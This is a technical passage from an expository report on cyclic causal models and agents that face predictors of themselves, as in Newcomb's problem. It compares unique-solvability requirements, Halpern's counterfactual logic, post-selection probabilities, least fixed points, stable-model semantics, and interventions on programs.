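The agent always outputs 0, so someone who only watched this system would see nothing wrong with it. But the agent cannot compare 0 with 1. Once we set the act, the forecast and the report depend only on each other. They behave like the copying program and its predictor if the act is 0, and like the contrary program and its predictor if the act is 1.

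The result for do(A = 0) is especially strange because A was already 0. In an acyclic model, setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. Here the old solution remains, but there is also a new one in which the forecast and the report are both 1. The equation A = P ruled out this second solution until the intervention removed it. In a simple model, the old solution would still satisfy the equations after the intervention, and no other solution could exist.

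If there are finitely many acts, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for every act to have exactly one solution. But an agent can sometimes rank its acts even when the condition fails. For example, if the model contains an irrelevant variable Z with the equation Z = Z, every act has many solutions, but the solutions for any given act all have the same payoff.

### Counterfactuals and the twin model

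Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something had been different, given what actually happened. Bongers and colleagues answer them with a twin model, which they credit to Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl. The twin model has two copies of every modelled variable, X and X′, with the same equations and shared noise. The unprimed copy describes what actually happened, and we make the hypothetical change to the primed copy. The twin of a simple model is also simple, so these questions have definite answers in simple models.

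*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* works through an example with consumption C and income I:

- C = 0.5 × I + 1 + noise
- I = 0.4 × C + 0.5 + noise

A policy multiplies the right-hand side of the income equation by 0.8 and then adds 1. A household with consumption of 1.6 and income of 1.2 satisfies the original equations only if the noise is 0 for consumption and 0.06 for income. Solving the primed equations under the policy with the same noise gives consumption of about 2.05 and income of about 2.10. The paper also proves that, for interventions that set variables to constants in a simple model, the twin model agrees with Pearl's standard procedure of inferring the noise from what we observed, changing the equations, and solving them again.

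Similarly, suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem with the fallible predictor took both boxes and received $1,001,000. The predictor must have made an error, so e = 1. If the agent had taken one box, the same noise would have made the prediction wrong again, and the large box would have been empty. Suppose instead that the agent took both boxes and received only $1,000. Then e = 0, and taking one box would have paid $1,000,000. In both cases, we set A to 0 in the actual copy and A′ to 1 in the hypothetical copy, so the agent's program does not affect either result.

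If we don't intervene on the actual act, the contrary program and its accurate predictor have no solution, so the unprimed half of their twin model has none, and neither does the twin model as a whole. We can still say what would happen if somebody set the contrary program's output to 1, but not what would have happened if it had output 1 instead of its actual output, because it has no actual output.

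### Self-loops and the variables we leave out

A variable has a self-loop if the other variables and the noise do not determine exactly one value for it. A variable can appear on the right-hand side of its own equation without having a self-loop. For example, x = x − x² has only the solution x = 0, so it is equivalent to x = 0, and x has no self-loop. With x = x or x = x + 1, x does have a self-loop. A simple model has no self-loops because it is uniquely solvable with respect to each single variable.

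Removing variables from a model often creates self-loops. If a model is uniquely solvable with respect to a set of variables, we can delete those variables and substitute their solution function wherever they occur. This is called marginalization, and Bongers and colleagues prove that it preserves the results of all interventions and counterfactuals that involve only the remaining variables. Deleting P from the copying program's model gives A = A, and deleting it from the contrary program's model gives A = 1 − A, which is the equation of the liar sentence.

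The same thing happens in any decision problem that passes the test for comparing acts. We can delete everything except the decision node, which leaves a single equation, A = h(A, e). Whether the agent's program has a consistent output depends only on this equation, which do(A = a) replaces.

### What the requirement excludes

The best reason to exclude models that are not simple is that their graphs can be misleading. Bongers and colleagues give this example:

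- x1 = e
- x2 = x2 × (1 − [x1 = x3]) + 1
- x3 = x3
- x4 = x3

There is no path along the arrows from x1 to x4. But the equation for x2 has a solution only if x3 = x1, so x4 must equal x1 too. If we set x1 to 5, x4 becomes 5. The statistician Radford Neal had already noticed in 2000 that an intervention could in this way affect variables that do not depend on the one we set.

Such effects would be hard to accept in a theory of decisions. Let L be a variable with the equation L = L and the possible values 0 and 1, and suppose that an agent runs the contrary program if L = 0 and outputs 0 if L = 1. With an accurate predictor, there is no solution in which L = 0, so L must be 1. The agent appears to control L merely by arranging to be paradoxical if L has the wrong value. In a simple model, an intervention can only affect variables that can be reached by following the arrows from the variable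 intervened on, so the agent cannot control L this way.

Researchers can also keep most of their usual methods when they work with simple models. With a modified rule for inferring independence from the graph, several algorithms that infer causes from data work on simple cyclic models much as they do on acyclic ones.

But the requirement also excludes models that seem sensible. In the market model that Bongers and colleagues discuss, demand falls and supply increases as the price rises, and the equation for the price is price = price + demand − supply. This equation holds whenever demand equals supply, whatever the price, so the price has a self-loop and the model is not simple. Yet the model has exactly one solution, both as it stands and after an intervention that sets the supply, and the twin model gives definite counterfactuals. If each $1 increase in price reduces demand by 2 units,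 then supplying 14 units instead of 10 would have made the price $2 lower. The model stops having exactly one solution only under more drastic interventions, such as setting demand and supply to different amounts, which leaves no price that satisfies the equation.

Excluding systems with several equilibria is a more serious loss. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) treats the equilibrium conditions of a game between agents as structural equations, and assumes that every strongly connected set of variables is uniquely solvable. Many ordinary games don't satisfy this assumption. If two drivers each want to drive on the same side of the road as the other, they can both drive on the left or both on the right. Their equations are the same as those of the copying program and its predictor, and some countries have adopted one solution and some the other.

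For an agent and a predictor, the requirement excludes both the contrary program's model, which has no solution, and the copying program's model, which has two. Excluding the first is reasonable if it is meant to describe a real agent facing a predictor that is always right, since no such pair can exist. But the copying program can face such a predictor without contradiction. Although its equations don't determine whether the agent takes one box or two, they imply that the prediction is correct and that the agent never receives $1,001,000. Both claims are true in both solutions, and we lose them if we reject the model for having more than one.

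## Keeping every solution and quantifying over them

We can keep both of the copying program's solutions and ask which statements are true in each. Halpern worked out this approach in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* for all models with finitely many variables and finitely many values for each variable, whether or not the equations have a solution.

### "Would" and "might"

We evaluate a counterfactual by fixing the noise, applying do(X = x), and listing all solutions of the resulting equations. "If X were x, Y would be y" is true if Y = y in every solution, and "If X were x, Y might be y" is true if Y = y in at least one. When there is exactly one solution, the two statements are equivalent and reduce to the ordinary reading of an intervention.

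The same test works without an intervention. For the copying program and its accurate predictor, "the agent takes one box" and "the agent takes both boxes" are both false, because each fails in one of the two solutions. But "the prediction is correct" is true, because it holds in both solutions.

The agent from the last section that copies a report P and also forecasts it has two solutions under do(A = 0) and none under do(A = 1), which gives these truth values:

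| Statement | If A were 0 | If A were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P would be 0 | false | true |
| P would be 1 | false | true |
| P would be 0 or 1 | true | true |
| P might be 0 | true | false |
| P might be 1 | true | false |

In the first column, the report could be either 0 or 1. In the second column, there are no solutions under do(A = 1). A "would" statement is false only if some solution contradicts it, so all "would" statements are vacuously true, including "P would be 0 and also 1". All "might" statements are false.

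Vacuous truth is dangerous for an agent that compares acts by their payoffs. The equations have no solution under do(A = 1), so "If A were 1, I would receive a million dollars" and "If A were 1, I would receive nothing" are both true. Halpern's language can express a safer claim, that at least one solution exists and Y = y in all of them. All such claims are false under do(A = 1), so the agent knows that something is wrong with the act, but it still has no payoff to compare.

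David Galles and Judea Pearl, whose axioms Halpern extended, seem to have used a language that contained only "would" statements joined by "and", with no "might" statements. Halpern points out that if there are infinitely many variables, some cyclic model has no solution under any intervention. All of these "would" statements are true in that model, so no set of them can be inconsistent, even if it looks contradictory.

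### Which principles fail

"Y would be y and Z would be z" always means the same as "it would be the case that Y is y and Z is z". Two similar principles hold when there is exactly one solution but fail in general:

- **"Or".** If Y would be 0 or 1, then either Y would be 0 or Y would be 1. This fails when there are several solutions, as in the first column above.
- **"Not".** Exactly one of "Y would be 0" and "Y would not be 0" is true. Both can be false if there are several solutions, and both are true if there are none.

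Halpern repairs the axioms by changing what "would" applies to. For example, one axiom for models with unique solutions is that there is some value y such that Y would be y. The repaired axiom is that Y would have some value or other, which holds even when the value differs between solutions.

Another axiom, composition, concerns setting a variable to a value it already has. Its "might" version holds because a solution with W = w remains a solution after do(W = w), which only replaces one equation the solution satisfies with another it satisfies. Halpern adds that a "would" version is also valid in every model: if W would be w and Y would be y, then Y would still be y after do(W = w). But the contrary program is a counterexample. It has no solution, so "A would be 1" and "P would be 0" are both vacuously true, yet P is 1 under do(A = 1). The agent with the report is a counterexample that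 doesn't rely on vacuous truth. A and P are both 0 in its only solution, but do(A = 0) adds a solution in which P is 1. Halpern's main theorem is unaffected because it uses the "might" version.

The least obvious axiom is reversibility. Suppose an assignment with Y = y and W = w solves the model under do(Y = y) and also under do(W = w). Then it solves the original model. The first intervention replaces only Y's equation, so the assignment satisfies all the others, including W's. The second replaces only W's equation, so the assignment satisfies Y's as well. For the copying program, do(A = 1) gives P = 1 and do(P = 1) gives A = 1, so (1, 1) is a solution. For the contrary program, do(A = 1) gives P = 1 but do(P = 1) gives A = 0, so the two solutions differ and the axiom doesn't apply.

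Halpern proves that his repaired axioms are sound and complete, which means they imply exactly the statements that are true in every model. According to *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021), one of these axioms is needed only because his statements can mention several settings of the noise at once. If we add the axiom that every intervention leaves exactly one solution, we get the logic of models with unique solutions. If we also add that no chain of influence leads back to its start, we get the logic of acyclic models.

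### Equations that allow several values

In Halpern's models, each variable has exactly one value once we set all the others. This rules out equations such as A = A, and it means we cannot always ignore the variables that a statement doesn't mention. In his example, each of three variables equals the xor of the other two. Under do(X = 0), the remaining equations are Y = Z and Z = Y, so Y can be either 0 or 1. No model with only X and Y could have this result, because Y would then have to be a function of X.

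Halpern suggests a more general model, in which a variable may have more than one possible value even after we set all the others. This would suit a coarse description that leaves out some of what determines the variable. It would also allow the equation A = A, and a market price that can take any value as long as supply equals demand. He expected his results to extend to these nondeterministic models, but he had not checked the details.

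A nondeterministic equation can have the same solutions as a loop but respond differently to an intervention. Suppose P can be 0 or 1 for no modelled reason, and A = P. The solutions are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the same as for the copying program and its accurate predictor. But under do(A = 1), the nondeterministic P might still be 0, whereas the accurate predictor's P must be 1. We therefore need the equations as well as the solutions to work out counterfactuals.

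### Are the solutions the closest possible worlds?

In the best-known philosophical account of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true if, among the possible worlds where A is true, B is true in all those closest to ours. Halpern's semantics also evaluates counterfactuals by what is true throughout a set of possibilities, so we might hope to identify the solutions after an intervention with the closest worlds.

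Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, consider closest-world models that contain a world for every assignment of values. In these models, the closest worlds obey the structural equations and keep the actual noise wherever possible. If the causal model is acyclic, the closest-world model agrees with it on every counterfactual whose "if" clause sets variables to particular values. Halpern and Pass credit this result to Halpern's earlier work.

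The agreement does not extend to every "if" clause. In their example, X and Y can be 0, 1 or 2, the equation for Y is Y = X, and X is actually 0. In a causal model, they count a claim beginning "if X were not 0" as true when *some* nonzero value of X gives the result. "If X were not 0, Y would be 1" and "if X were not 0, Y would be 2" are then both true. In a closest-world model, the two claims cannot both be true if there is any world where X is not 0.

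Halpern and Pass consider only acyclic models. In his 2011 paper, Halpern shows that the match with closest worlds breaks down for cyclic models, even if they have exactly one solution under every intervention. We can see how this happens with three people deciding whether to go to a party:

- Bea goes if Ann goes and Cal doesn't.
- Cal goes if Bea goes and Ann doesn't.
- Ann goes if Cal goes and Bea doesn't.

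In the only solution, nobody goes. If we make Ann go, Bea goes and Cal doesn't. If we make Bea go, Cal goes and Ann doesn't. If we make Cal go, Ann goes and Bea doesn't.

No ordering of worlds by closeness gives all three results. Consider a closest world in which at least one of the three goes, and suppose Ann goes there. It is then also a closest world in which Ann goes, so Bea goes and Cal doesn't. But then it is also a closest world in which Bea goes, and Cal goes in every such world. The same contradiction arises if we start with Bea or Cal.

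The argument depends on supposing that at least one person goes, which is an "or" statement that no do(X = x) can express. Galles and Pearl left the closest-world axioms about "or" out of their comparison of the two frameworks because their language had no "or". Halpern argues that these axioms also have consequences for statements without "or".

Having several solutions also conflicts with the standard closest-world account of counterfactuals, in which the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is. On that account, if A and P are both actually 0, then "if A were 0, P would be 0" must be true. For the agent with the report it is false, because do(A = 0) adds a second solution in which P is not 0.

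### Giving each solution a probability

"Might" does not tell us how likely a solution is. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, by Carla Ferradini, Victor Gitton and V. Vilasini, gives a rule for assigning probabilities to solutions. For an agent and an accurate predictor, it works like this:

1. Cut the arrow from A to P. Let P read a new random variable R instead, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The equations are now P = R and A = g(P), which have no cycle.
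2. Work out A for each value of R.
3. Keep only the cases in which A = R, and rescale their probabilities so that they add up to 1.

| Program | Values of R kept | Share of runs kept | Result for (A, P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 1 | half | (1, 1) for certain |
| Constant 0 | 0 | half | (0, 0) for certain |
| Copying | 0 and 1 | all | (0, 0) or (1, 1), each with probability ½ |
| Contrary | neither | none | undefined |

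Keeping only the runs that pass a test is called post-selection. The method is modelled on a protocol for teleporting quantum states. In a larger model, we cut enough arrows to remove every cycle. Ferradini and colleagues prove that the result does not depend on which cuts we choose.

They also derive a formula that needs no cutting. For each assignment x, it adds up the probabilities of the noise values for which x is a solution, then divides by N, the average number of solutions. The rule excludes models that have no solution for any noise value with positive probability, because N would be zero. The contrary program with an accurate predictor is such a model, and post-selection cannot help with it because there are no successful runs to select.

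In an acyclic model, the probability of an assignment is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. Ferradini and colleagues prove that this product rule works for a cyclic model exactly when the model is averagely uniquely solvable (N = 1). Suppose the agent copies a prediction that is wrong with probability 0.1. The products for (0, 0) and (1, 1) are each 0.9, so we must divide by their sum, N = 1.8, to get probabilities of one half each. If the error probability is one half, the products are already one half each, so N = 1.

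The division can also change the probabilities of the noise. With the copying program, only error-free runs have solutions, so a predictor with a 10% error rate becomes infallible. If the agent runs the contrary program, only runs with errors have solutions, so the predictor is always wrong. This happens even if the error rate is one in a million, so we can't treat a perfect predictor as the limit of predictors with smaller and smaller error rates.

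Ferradini and colleagues give a similar example with two independent random bits, x3 and x4, that feed into a loop with x1 = x2 xor x3 and x2 = x1 xor x4. The loop has two solutions if the bits are equal and none if they differ, so under the rule the bits are always equal. The paper treats this as a selection effect, like the correlation that appears between two independent causes when we look only at cases with a certain common effect. It offers a graphical test, called p-separation, for which variables must remain independent despite such effects. The rule is a reasonable description of what we would observe in runs that happen to be consistent, but a much less reasonable account of what an agent can bring about, since choosing a program would then control errors that nothing in the model causes.

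### Are equal weights an added assumption?

The equations A = P and P = A require only that A and P be equal, so any probabilities for the two solutions would satisfy them. The rule may therefore seem to give each solution probability one half only because R was uniform.

Ferradini and colleagues reply that R need not be uniform. If R is 0 with probability ¾, the test must compensate, for example by keeping a third of the runs in which A and R are both 0 and all the runs in which both are 1. For the copying program, the runs kept from each group make up a quarter of all runs, so each solution again has probability ½. They prove that no permitted combination of R and test changes the final probabilities.

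This is a good answer to the objection that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of R, but it relies on the definition's limits on which combinations are permitted. In the runs we keep, R must have the same distribution as the variable it replaces, whatever that distribution is. This rules out combining the biased R with the plain test A = R, which would make the copying program output 0 with probability ¾. The requirement makes sense for an arrow that only carries a value from one place to another. It doesn't explain why an actual agent and predictor would end up in either solution equally often, and a predictor that starts by guessing that people take both boxes might well favour (0, 0).

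The reply also leaves open how to weight noise values with different numbers of solutions. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent runs the copying program, which has two solutions, or always takes one box, which has one. The rule gives all three possibilities equal weight, so the coin selects the copying program with probability ⅔ and the large box is full with probability ⅔. If we instead kept the coin fair and split each outcome's probability equally among its solutions, the box would be full with probability ¾.

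The rule applies only to variables with finitely many values, because an exact match between continuous variables usually has probability zero. Ferradini and colleagues leave interventions to future work. If we apply the rule to the agent with the report after each intervention, it gives each solution probability one half under do(A = 0), but it gives no distribution under do(A = 1). Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, avoid this problem by specifying a distribution for each intervention directly instead of solving equations, so they have to supply the missing distribution themselves.

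### When does having no solution imply having several?

If interventions set variables to constants, a program can have no solution in some cases without ever having several, and the reverse is also possible. The contrary program has no solution without an intervention, but setting A, P or both leaves exactly one. The copying program starts with two solutions, and setting its variables always leaves at least one.

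Having no solution and having several are linked problems if we may replace the agent's whole program. Suppose the agent has k possible acts, and the rest of the model maps each act to one observation. A program maps each possible observation to an act. For any given act, exactly 1/k of all programs respond to the resulting observation with that same act, which makes the act a solution for those programs. Since there are k acts, the average number of solutions per program is exactly one. If some program has no solution, another must have several, and vice versa.

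The four programs in Newcomb's problem have one, one, two and zero solutions. With three acts and an accurate predictor, there are 27 programs. Of these, 8 have no solution, 12 have one, 6 have two and 1 has three, for a total of 27 solutions. The argument also works for several agents if we count combinations of programs and combinations of acts.

Ferradini and colleagues point to a related result by Ä. Baumeler and S. Wolf in quantum information theory, about parties who exchange signals with no fixed order of who acts first. Such an arrangement is logically consistent only if it has exactly one fixed point whatever the parties do with the signals they receive. An accurate predictor that shows its prediction to the agent fails this condition, because the agent could run a program that does the opposite of whatever is predicted.

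## Treating endless self-simulation as an undefined value

The accounts so far treat A = g(P) and P = A as conditions that the act and the prediction must satisfy together. We could instead read them as instructions: to find the act, first find the prediction, and to find the prediction, run the agent. The equations then mean whatever the run produces, and if the run never ends, the act has the value "undefined". Computer scientists use this idea to give meanings to programs that call themselves. It gives every system in this report a unique meaning, including the contrary program and its accurate predictor.

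### Loops in ordinary programs

In *Lecture Notes on Denotational Semantics*, Fiore (2022) introduces the idea with a loop that, while X is above 0, multiplies Y by X and then reduces X by 1. Running the loop is the same as checking X and, if it is above 0, doing those two steps once and then running the whole loop again. So the function w that the loop computes, from starting values to final values, has to satisfy an equation with w on both sides, w = f(w).

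To solve it, we start with the function undefined everywhere and apply f repeatedly. The first application gives a function defined only if X is 0 or less, in which case the loop stops at once. The second also covers X = 1, the third X = 2, and so on. Together they give a function that multiplies Y by the factorial of X whenever X is positive, as a computer running the loop would.

The loop "while true, do nothing" has the equation w = w, which every function satisfies. But a computer running this loop never finishes, so the right solution is the function that is undefined everywhere. The copying program's equation, A = A, has the same problem. In the late 1960s, Dana Scott began to develop domain theory, a general theory of which solution to choose.

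### The information order and Kleene's fixed-point theorem

Let each variable take the value 0, 1 or undefined, written ⊥. We order these values by how much information they carry. Undefined is below both 0 and 1, but neither 0 nor 1 is below the other, because they carry different information. We write x ⊑ y if x equals y or is below it. For several variables, the relation must hold for each one, so (1, ⊥) ⊑ (1, 1).

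A function F is monotone if x ⊑ y implies F(x) ⊑ F(y), so learning more about the input can tell us more about the output but never makes us take anything back. On the three values, F is monotone only if F(⊥) = ⊥ or F is constant, a result Fiore sets as an exercise. Of the 27 functions, 11 are monotone. Each of the other 16 gives a definite answer when its input is undefined and a different result for some definite input, so a program computing it would have to detect that another computation will never finish.

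A monotone function F is continuous if, for every chain x0 ⊑ x1 ⊑ x2 ⊑ … with least upper bound x, F(x) is the least upper bound of F(x0), F(x1), F(x2) and so on. Roughly, a continuous function needs only a finite amount of information about its input to produce any finite part of its output. With finitely many variables and three values each, every chain eventually stops changing, so every monotone function is continuous.

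Kleene's fixed-point theorem (a different result from his recursion theorem, and one that Fiore calls Tarski's) applies when there is a least element ⊥ and every chain has a least upper bound. It states that every continuous F has a least fixed point, which is the least upper bound of ⊥, F(⊥), F(F(⊥)) and so on. The proof has three steps:

1. Since ⊥ is below everything, ⊥ ⊑ F(⊥). Applying F to both sides gives F(⊥) ⊑ F(F(⊥)), and repeating this shows that the sequence is a chain.
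2. Let x be its least upper bound. By continuity, F(x) is the least upper bound of the same chain without its first element. Removing that element doesn't change the bound, so F(x) = x.
3. Let y be any other fixed point. Then ⊥ ⊑ y, so F(⊥) ⊑ F(y) = y, and so on for every element of the chain. Therefore x ⊑ y.

For an agent with an accurate predictor, we substitute P = A and let F be the agent's program g, extended to the input ⊥. Subtracting an undefined number from 1 gives an undefined result, so F(⊥) = ⊥ for the contrary program.

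| Program | ⊥, F(⊥), F(F(⊥)), … | Least fixed point | Solutions for A over 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | ⊥, 1, 1, … | 1 | 1 |
| Constant 0 | ⊥, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0 |
| Copying | ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, … | undefined | 0 and 1 |
| Contrary | ⊥, ⊥, ⊥, … | undefined | none |

The copying and contrary programs get the same value because both wait for a prediction that never arrives. This matches what happens if the predictor runs the agent to predict its output.

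### Programs that ignore the prediction

The table assumes that the constant programs don't wait for the prediction. Whether they do can depend on the programming language. Suppose an agent's program is f(predict(me)), where f returns 1 for any input. A language with strict evaluation, such as Python, computes predict(me) before starting f, so if the predictor simulates the agent, the program never halts. A language with lazy evaluation, such as Haskell, computes an input only when the program uses it. Since f never uses its input, the program outputs 1.

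Under strict evaluation, F(⊥) = ⊥ and F(0) = F(1) = 1. The least fixed point is now ⊥, or undefined, even though A = 1 is still the only solution over {0, 1}. An agent that would take one box whatever the prediction could fail to take any box because it waits for the prediction before choosing.

The same thing can happen to agents that need the prediction. The three-act agent from the discussion of simple models chooses twice the predicted number, modulo 3. Its only solution is 0, but doubling an undefined number gives an undefined result, so the least fixed point is undefined. Choosing the least fixed point thus settles the cases with several solutions or none, but it also discards some unique solutions that running the program would never find.

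### Kripke's theory of truth

The philosopher Saul Kripke used a similar construction for sentences in 1975. At first, no sentence has a truth value. Sentences that don't mention truth, such as "Snow is white", get theirs from the facts. Then "'Snow is white' is true" gets a value, followed by sentences about that sentence, and so on. A compound sentence gets a value as soon as the values of its parts determine one, so "A or B" is true once A is true, even if B has no value yet. The process eventually reaches a least fixed point, although it may have to continue past infinitely many stages if the language has sentences about all of its own sentences.

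A sentence is called grounded if it has a truth value in this fixed point. The liar ("This sentence is not true") and the truth-teller ("This sentence is true") are ungrounded, because finding either one's truth value requires already knowing it.

Kripke also considered the other fixed points, which distinguish the two sentences. The truth-teller is true in some of them and false in others, but the liar has no truth value in any. The copying and contrary programs differ in the same way. Over the three values, A = A has the fixed points ⊥, 0 and 1, while A = 1 − A has only ⊥.

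Kripke's notion of an intrinsic fixed point can recover the unique solutions that the least fixed point discards. A fixed point is intrinsic if it never conflicts with another, meaning that no sentence is true in one and false in the other. The strict program that outputs 1 whatever its prediction has the fixed points ⊥ and 1, which don't conflict, so 1 is intrinsic. The copying program's fixed points 0 and 1 do conflict, so only ⊥ is intrinsic. However, we find the intrinsic value by examining all the fixed points from outside, while the program itself is still waiting for its prediction.

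### Loops in logic programs

A logic program is a list of rules for deriving statements from other statements. A rule can include a negative condition, as in "the shop is open if it is not a holiday". A statement normally counts as false if nothing supports it. For the copying program and its predictor, the rules might be "the agent one-boxes if the prediction is one-boxing" and "the prediction is one-boxing if the agent one-boxes". For the contrary program, the first rule becomes "the agent one-boxes if the prediction is not one-boxing".

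Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, proposed a way to decide what such rules mean. First, we guess which statements are true. We delete every rule with a condition "not X" where X is in the guess, and delete the negative conditions from the remaining rules. Then we assume no statements are true and derive everything we can from the rules that are left. If the result is exactly the original guess, the guess is a stable model.

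For the copying program, we can't derive either statement without assuming the other. The only stable model makes both false, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The contrary program has no stable model. If we guess that the prediction is not one-boxing, the rules let us derive that the prediction is one-boxing. If we guess that it is one-boxing, the rules don't let us derive that guess.

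Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf (1991), in *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs*, proposed a three-valued alternative that also makes unsupported positive loops false but leaves the contrary program undefined. According to Przymusinski, every logic program has at least one three-valued stable model, and the smallest of these is the well-founded model, so every program has a well-founded model. A third reading, the Kripke–Kleene semantics, leaves positive loops undefined too. Martin (2008), in *Logic Programming Revisited from a Classical Standpoint*, counts all three among the field's most successful readings.

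| Reading | Copying | Contrary |
|---|---|---|
| Least fixed point, Kripke–Kleene | undefined | undefined |
| Well-founded model | 0 | undefined |
| Stable models | 0 | none |

The copying program's value of 0 depends on how we phrase the rules. Suppose we record the prediction as "two-boxing" instead. The rules become "the agent one-boxes if the prediction is not two-boxing" and "the prediction is two-boxing if the agent does not one-box". The agent and predictor are the same as before, but now there are two stable models, one for each act, and the well-founded model leaves both statements undefined. If we describe both the act and the prediction in terms of two-boxing, the positive loop returns, but now the agent does not two-box by default, so it gets the million.

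Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model* gives a similar example about a game in which a position is winning if a player can move from it to one that isn't. The only moves are from a to b, from b to a, and from c to d. Since d has no moves, it is not winning, and c is. The well-founded model leaves a and b undefined, while the game has two stable models, one in which a is winning and b isn't, and one in which b is winning and a isn't. Two players who start at a can move back and forth forever, so "undefined" seems the better description of the game. The default of false suits a database, where a missing entry usually means that something is false. We have no comparable reason to assume that an agent takes two boxes just because nothing supports its taking one.

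### Interventions on three-valued equations

The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with a constant. Constant functions are continuous, so the system still has exactly one least fixed point after any intervention. Under do(A = 1), the chain of values for the agent and its predictor is (⊥, ⊥), (1, ⊥), (1, 1) for all four programs.

The agent that copies a report and forecasts it does less well. Once we set its act, the forecast and the report each require the other's value first, so both are undefined under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1). Claims about the agent's payoff are no longer vacuously true, but it still cannot compare the acts.

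Setting a variable to the definite value it already has in the least fixed point never changes that fixed point. The old values still satisfy the equations, so the new least fixed point cannot contain more information than the old one. It cannot contain less either, because the intervention only supplies a value earlier than the equations would have. So the principle of composition holds here, although it can fail when we quantify over all solutions.

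### Interventions on running programs

We can also intervene on the program itself instead of on equations that describe it. In *From Programs to Causal Models*, Icard defines an intervention as a change to the program's code that holds certain variables at fixed values. The altered program first sets these variables, then runs as before but ignores every instruction to change them. In *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, Ibeling and Icard (2018) work out the logic of the resulting "would" statements. "If X were x, Y would be y" is true if Y = y at the end of every halting run of the altered program.

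Composition fails on this definition. In Icard's example, Bea and Cam would each like to help their neighbour Alf if he were in trouble, but neither wants to go if the other is already there. Nobody is there at first, and the program does the following:

1. If Alf is in trouble and Cam is not there, Bea decides to go.
2. If Alf is in trouble and Bea is not there, Cam decides to go.
3. Bea goes if she has decided to.
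4. Cam goes if he has decided to.

If we intervene to put Alf in trouble, Bea and Cam both decide to go before either arrives, so both go. If we also hold Bea's presence fixed from the start, Cam sees her in step 2 and stays at home. So Bea and Cam would both go if Alf were in trouble, but Cam would not go if Alf were in trouble and Bea were there. The program halts with a single result in both cases, so missing or multiple solutions do not cause the failure.

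Reading the four steps as structural equations gives a different answer. When Alf is in trouble, Bea and Cam each go exactly when the other doesn't. The equations then have two solutions, and exactly one neighbour goes in each. The program's actual result, in which both go, is not a solution. The least fixed point of the equations leaves both neighbours undefined. Running a program gives the least fixed point only if the program looks up each value when it needs it. A program that stores values and overwrites them, as this one does, need not give the least fixed point.

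Someone could object that composition fails only because the example leaves out the times at which things happen. Ibeling and Icard accept that adding times would block the example, but they think requiring them is too strict, because we may not know the order of steps inside a program that we can only use as a black box. Their example is an image generator that produces clouds and a blue sky when asked for a city, but might leave out the clouds when asked for a city with a blue sky.

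Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, do include the times. In their models, each variable's next value depends on the variables' previous values, and an intervention fixes a variable at one particular step. They prove that such models, with infinitely many variables, can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. As an illustration, let the contrary program's next act be 1 − P and the next prediction be A. Starting from (0, 0), the pair (A, P) cycles forever through (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0). Fixing A at 0 in the first step only delays the cycle by one step. Permanently holding A at 1 ends the cycle, and the pair settles at (1, 1).

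Programs can also detect interventions on themselves. Ibeling and Icard describe a program that copies a variable, tries to flip it, and checks whether it changed. If it didn't, something is holding it fixed. An agent could therefore behave differently when somebody fixes its output, even at the value it would have chosen anyway. Because a program can have a separate branch for each intervention, few general principles about interventions hold for all programs. It is still true that if X were x, X would be x, and that whatever follows logically from things that would be true would also be true.

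Intervening on the program also differs from intervening on the equations when an agent simulates itself. If we hold the contrary program's output at 1, its other instructions still run, including the one that calls the predictor. The predictor then simulates an unaltered copy of the agent, which calls the predictor again, so the program never halts. Every "would" statement is vacuously true, as it is when equations have no solution. Replacing the equation for A avoids this because the agent's program no longer needs to run.

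Equations and programs agree on a restricted class of models. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, consider programs that meet three conditions: they have a result under every computable intervention, their variables can influence only later variables, and their results don't change when we fix a variable at the value it would have anyway. They prove that these programs support the same conditionals as computable structural equations whose variables have a similar order in time. Composition holds for this class. But the ordering rules out cycles, so we can't use the result to decide which reading is right for an agent that depends on a prediction of itself.

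### Can an agent use an undefined value?

The best argument for least fixed points is that they always exist, are unique, and describe what a machine does if it evaluates the equations by looking up values as needed. They also avoid the strange side effects of requiring every variable to be 0 or 1. For example, an agent that becomes contrary when a coin lands heads cannot force the coin to land tails. The coin stays fair, and the agent's act is undefined if the coin lands heads. An undefined act also doesn't affect unrelated parts of the model, whereas a contradiction anywhere leaves the whole model without a solution.

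But an agent cannot take an undefined number of boxes. If it compares acts by their payoffs, an undefined payoff gives it nothing to compare. We could assign a payoff, such as zero, to never finishing, but the agent could use that payoff only if it knew that it would never finish.

Anyone with the equations of a finite model can find this out. Each step of the chain either gives a definite value to at least one more variable or changes nothing, which ends the process. With n variables, the chain therefore stops changing after at most n steps. Programs in general have no such limit. Ibeling and Icard prove that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it would halt with a given result after a given intervention.

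Even when an agent can check whether its prediction is undefined, acting on the answer changes the agent's own equation. Suppose the contrary program outputs 0 whenever its prediction is undefined. Then F(⊥) = 0, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 0, so F has no fixed point even with ⊥ as a third value. F is not monotone, so Kleene's theorem doesn't apply to it. Tarlecki's *Semantics & Verification* lists testing whether something is defined as a typical non-continuous function. An agent can run the check on a simpler program, but it can't correctly run it on itself and then respond in this way.

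The usual reply is that real agents have deadlines. An agent cannot always know whether a computation will finish, but it can check after a minute whether the computation has finished. If it hasn't, the agent can use a default answer. This guarantees that the agent acts, but its action may depend on the default and the time limit.

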